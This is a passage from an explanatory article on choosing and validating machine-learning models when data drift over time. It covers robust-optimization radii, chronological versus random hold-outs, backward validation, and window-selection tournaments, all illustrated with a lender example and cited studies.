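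Letting some features move more than others can make the ball less pessimistic. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025) ask an analyst for a range ±u for each numerical feature and the probability p that its change stays inside that range. Moving the feature by one unit uses −log(1 − p)/u of the radius. Suppose reported income stays within $2,000 with probability 90%, and reported debt within $500 with probability 99%. A $1,000 change uses 1.15 for income and 9.2 for debt, so a radius of 2.3 lets every applicant's income move by $2,000 or every applicant's debt by $250. The method assumes that changes have no trend and that labels stay fixed, so it suits changes caused by a reworded application form better than a boundary that keeps turning in one direction.

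A radius can also come from past forecast errors. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains the radius to match a high quantile of its one-step-ahead forecast errors. At the 90th percentile, the training loss is 0.9 when the radius is one unit too small and 0.1 when it is one unit too large. The method then adjusts the radius to improve the resulting decisions. A lender who refits yearly would need errors from year-ahead forecasts, and a short record contains few of them.

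Duchi and Namkoong's rule of thumb is to tune k and the radius on the worst of five equal held-out groups, sorted by outcome. This works for numerical outcomes, but the rotating simulation has only two outcomes, and by symmetry a classifier has the same expected loss on both. The worst group's loss is then the mean loss, so with plenty of data the rule would select ERM. They also suggest grouping by loss, but in that simulation the worst fifth of losses averages at least 1 for every linear model, so none can beat the model that predicts nothing, which scores exactly 1.

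### Random and time-ordered hold-outs

ERM minimises average loss on today's distribution, and a random hold-out estimates that same loss, so the hold-out favours ERM. In the lender's case, an analyst relying on it would choose ERM however fast the boundary drifts. If the analyst also used it to tune the radius, they would select only as much robustness as helps against overfitting.

Random splitting is sometimes appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, gives the example of two analysts with the same transaction records. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random test set resembles the cases she will examine. Bob wants to block fraud in new transactions, so he needs a test set from a later period than his training data.

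Choosing a random or a chronological split can reverse the ranking of models. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared two families of models on records from a Canadian ship, and the family that did better under random splits did worse under a chronological split. With random splits, every model's training and test scores were close, so the usual check for overfitting showed no problem. In the chronological test, the tree ensembles' training and test scores diverged sharply.

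In other cases the scores fall but the best model stays the same. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) predicted when children could switch from intravenous to oral treatment. Testing on the latest 20% of patients instead of a random sample lowered the AUC of logistic regression from 0.847 to 0.780, but it remained the best of six models.

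A time-ordered test also has to match how long the model will be used. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) recommends separating the test data from the training data by the period for which the model will run without an update. Suppose that period is 60 months for the lender. A test on the first 12 months after training would favour ERM by 0.071, and a test at month 60 would favour smaller weights by 0.149, but the average over all 60 months favours smaller weights by only 0.011. The average is the relevant figure, so the test should cover the full 60 months.

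A single test period may be unusual, so *Beyond IID* repeats the test with earlier cutoffs. A lender with ten years of records and a model that will run for one year could train on the first nine years and test on the tenth, then train on the first eight and test on the ninth, and so on. The benchmark stops when less than half of the data would remain for training.

### When holding out recent data does harm

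Many training procedures also need a validation set for choosing settings or deciding when to stop. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* found that using the latest records for validation can make models worse, even though it seems the natural choice under drift. On a benchmark of tabular data split by time, choosing the validation set at random from the pre-test records improved 11 methods by an average of 2.17%. The final test still used later data, so the result doesn't justify choosing test sets at random.

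Holding out the latest records for validation has two drawbacks. It removes the most relevant data from training, and in a controlled comparison of three methods, avoiding the resulting lag in the training data improved performance by 1.62%. It also makes the time from training to validation shorter than the time from training to test, so validation favours models suited to a smaller shift. Reducing this mismatch improved performance by 0.59%.

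The proposed alternative trains on the newest records and validates on older ones, leaving about the same time gap between them as between the training and test data. It improved performance by 2.18%, about as much as random validation did. Relative to the original split, it raised the standard deviation between runs by 17%, while random validation raised it by 154%.

Validating backwards in time assumes that the past differs from the present in the same way as the future will. This holds exactly for a boundary that turns at a constant speed, since a classifier's loss is the same whether the true boundary is 12° behind it or 12° ahead. The assumption fails if the drift speeds up. If a model takes little compute to train, a simpler solution is to choose the settings on the latest records and then refit on all the records. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025)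 argues that the choice of validation set and methods for adapting to drift have largely separate effects, so a lender can improve both.

### Comparing many models on changing data

A lender with dozens of candidates also has to decide how much old validation data to use, which involves the same trade-off as the window for refitting. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, choose the validation window separately for each pair of models:

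1. For each possible window, compute the average difference between the two models' losses and an allowance for sampling error.
2. Estimate the drift error from how far that average departs from those of shorter windows, beyond what sampling error would explain.
3. Use the window where the two errors have the smallest sum, and keep the model with the lower loss there.

Further rounds compare the winners until one model remains. Using the difference between two models' losses helps because drift often raises both. Over the lender's first 30 months, ERM's loss rises by 0.16, but the difference between its loss and the other classifier's changes by only 0.08, so older records stay useful for longer.

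In tests, the method performed nearly as well as the best of five fixed windows, without needing that window to be specified in advance. When predicting apartment prices in Dubai, its squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for a four-month window and 0.095 for the longest window. When estimating the share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints, its error was 2.4 thousandths, compared with 1.7 for a 64-week window and 4.5 for a four-week window. But the method chooses the best model for the current period, so at launch it would choose ERM for the lender even if the model had to last 60 months.

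In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply a similar tournament to candidates that differ in both model type and training window. They argue that the two should be chosen together, because a flexible model needs more data and so must use older data. In one of their examples, the true relation is a straight line with a drifting slope, plus a wave of height 0.1. When the slope drifts by 0.000001 per step, the upper bound on the error, ignoring constants, is 0.011 for a linear model and 0.004 for a flexible one, each with its best window. When the slope drifts by 0.01 per step, the bounds are 0.11 and 0.16, so the linear model has the better guarantee even though it can't represent the wave.

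In a test on the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016, the tournament had an R² of 0.049 relative to a forecast of zero, 14% higher than that of the best fixed window. In the 2001 recession, its R² was 0.125, compared with 0.071 for ordinary cross-validation. The 2008 downturn lasted longer, so fixed windows had time to catch up, and the best long window reached 0.039, compared with 0.041 for the tournament.
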